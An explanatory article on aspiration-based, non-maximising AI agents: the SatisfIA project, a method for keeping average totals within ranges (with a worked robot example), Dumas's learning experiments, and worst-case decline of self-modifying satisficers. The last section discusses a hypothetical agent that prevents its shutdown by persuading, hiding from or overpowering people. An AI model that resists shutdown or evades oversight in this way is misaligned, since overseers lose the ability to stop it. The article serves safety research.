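By step 67, the agent may have turned itself into something that gains nothing by its original standard, even though it never accepted a loss that it measured at the time as more than 0.01. With γ = 0.99, reaching that point takes more than 900 steps.

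A mistaken goal does less damage here than accepting slightly inferior actions. An agent that always picks the best action by a score that is wrong by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2 from any step onwards. This limit doesn't grow, because the agent refuses any modification that looks worse by that score. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents with wrong beliefs about their environment or the wrong discount factor. An agent with any of these errors that also accepts slightly inferior actions can still deteriorate exponentially.

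These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. Someone who inspected the agent occasionally could catch the decline long before step 67. Without such checks, a small initial tolerance doesn't guarantee that later losses will be small.

### Passing a range from one step to the next

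Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project on agents that don't maximise, hosted by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The project states goals as ranges, which it calls aspirations. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. A satisficer still treats a higher score as better but stops early. SatisfIA's agents have no such score, and a result above the range misses the goal as much as one below it.

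Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give a method for keeping an average total within a range over many steps. It can handle several quantities at once, but with one quantity it works roughly like this:

1. For each situation, calculate the lowest and highest average totals that the agent can still achieve.
2. Choose an action freely. If the range doesn't fit what is achievable after that action, move it until it does, and shrink it if it is too wide.
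3. If the range had to move, choose another action that needs a move in the opposite direction. Pick between the two at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average within the original range.
4. After seeing what happens, set a range for the remaining steps in proportion to what is still achievable.

Suppose a robot has two shifts to make 8 to 10 parts on average. In the first shift it can make none, five or ten. Its machine then breaks down with probability one half. If the machine still works, the robot can make up to ten more in the second shift.

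The robot chooses to make five parts in the first shift. The average total it can still achieve is between 5 and 10, so the target range of 8 to 10 doesn't need to be adjusted. The middle of that range is 9, which is 80% of the way from 5 to 10, so in the second shift the robot aims for 80% of the way from the least to the most it can make. If the machine works, this means eight parts, with a range of 7 to 9, and if it doesn't, the robot makes none. The average total is between 5 + ½ × 7 = 8.5 and 5 + ½ × 9 = 9.5, which is within the required 8 to 10.

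A robot that simply subtracted the five parts it had made from its target would aim for 3 to 5 more. Since the machine breaks down half the time, the robot's average total would be at most 7.5.

If the robot had freely chosen to make ten parts first, the achievable average would have been 10 to 15, and the range would have moved up to 10 to 12. The robot could offset this by sometimes making none, which would move the range down to 3 to 5. If it made ten with probability 5/7 and none with probability 2/7, the range would again average 8 to 10.

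The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the robot ends up with five parts half the time and 12 to 14 the other half, so it never makes the 8 to 10 parts its owner may have wanted. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the total from varying much. Their method also allows goals stated as probabilities, such as at least a 95% chance of one event and at most a 1% chance of another.

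Because many actions can satisfy a range, the agent can choose safer ones. One proposed criterion is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. If every action has a single, distinct result, this is the logarithm of the number of futures the agent could bring about. A position with three possible futures scores 1.1 nats, and one with 1,000 scores 6.9. Favouring low scores opposes the tendency to keep options open, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't apply because the agent's choice then depends on more than the value of the outcomes. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default behaviour, perhaps learned from people.

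Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures, since a safety measure can be flawed too. They suggest that the agent instead choose at random, with safer actions more likely. They do not test how much safety their proposed criteria add.

An agent with this design can start as a satisficer, with a range that extends to the highest achievable total. As the range moves and shrinks, its upper end can drop below the maximum, so the agent rules out maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. The guarantee depends on the agent having an accurate model of the environment, facing a finite number of situations, and never returning to an earlier one.

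### Tests with learning agents

Most agents have to learn what each action leads to. In 2023, Dumas adapted two standard learning methods so that an agent would aim for a given average reward instead of the highest one. He tested them on repeated choices among slot machines, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty room with a goal in one corner. He scaled the rewards so that a maximiser would get 1.

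At every step, the simplest version aimed for a value a fixed fraction of the way from the lowest available value to the highest. This fraction predicted the total reward for the slot machines, but it does not do so in general. In one small example, aiming halfway at each step earns only 5 out of a possible 20.

Dumas then gave the agent a target for its total reward and compared two ways of updating it. Subtracting each reward from the target can leave the agent with a target it can't reach. In one example, an agent aiming for 10 sometimes gets 15 straight away. It can't lose the extra 5, so its average is 12.5. Rescaling the target to what is still achievable solves this in theory, but subtraction was more stable in the experiments.

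Rescaling is harder to learn because it needs accurate estimates of an action's value and of the best and worst outcomes that could follow. A maximiser only needs to know which action is best, so it can succeed even if all its estimates are much too low. In the slot-machine task, estimates that were too low led the agent to maximise at the start of each episode by taking the most rewarding actions. *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a post on this work, describes how the agent then learned to avoid rewards late in the episode, which brought its average total close to the target.

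A later version learned the upper and lower limits separately. With a million training steps instead of 100,000, rescaling did about as well as subtraction in the slot-machine and boat tasks, but the method still did poorly in the empty room. Dumas concludes that the approach isn't yet stable enough to replace maximising methods. The tests measured how closely the agents met their targets, not whether meeting a target leads to better results than maximising by some other standard.

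### Modest goals that other people oppose

A critic of the project objects that conflicting goals are a more basic danger than maximisation. An agent that wants a few trillion paperclips, and no more, might still threaten humanity. People would shut it down if they knew its plan, so its surest way to finish might be to prevent them from stopping it.

One of the researchers replied that a safe system should refuse such a task because it obviously conflicts with what other people want, and that people may need to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. The researcher said that aspirations may be necessary for a safe design but are not sufficient on their own.

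An agent that needs only a 95% chance of success has less motive for conflict than one that seeks the highest possible chance, because it doesn't have to remove every remote threat to its plan. But if people are more than 5% likely to stop it, every acceptable plan has to reduce that chance, whether by persuading them, hiding from them or overpowering them. Narrowing the range for the number of paperclips doesn't affect which of these the agent chooses.
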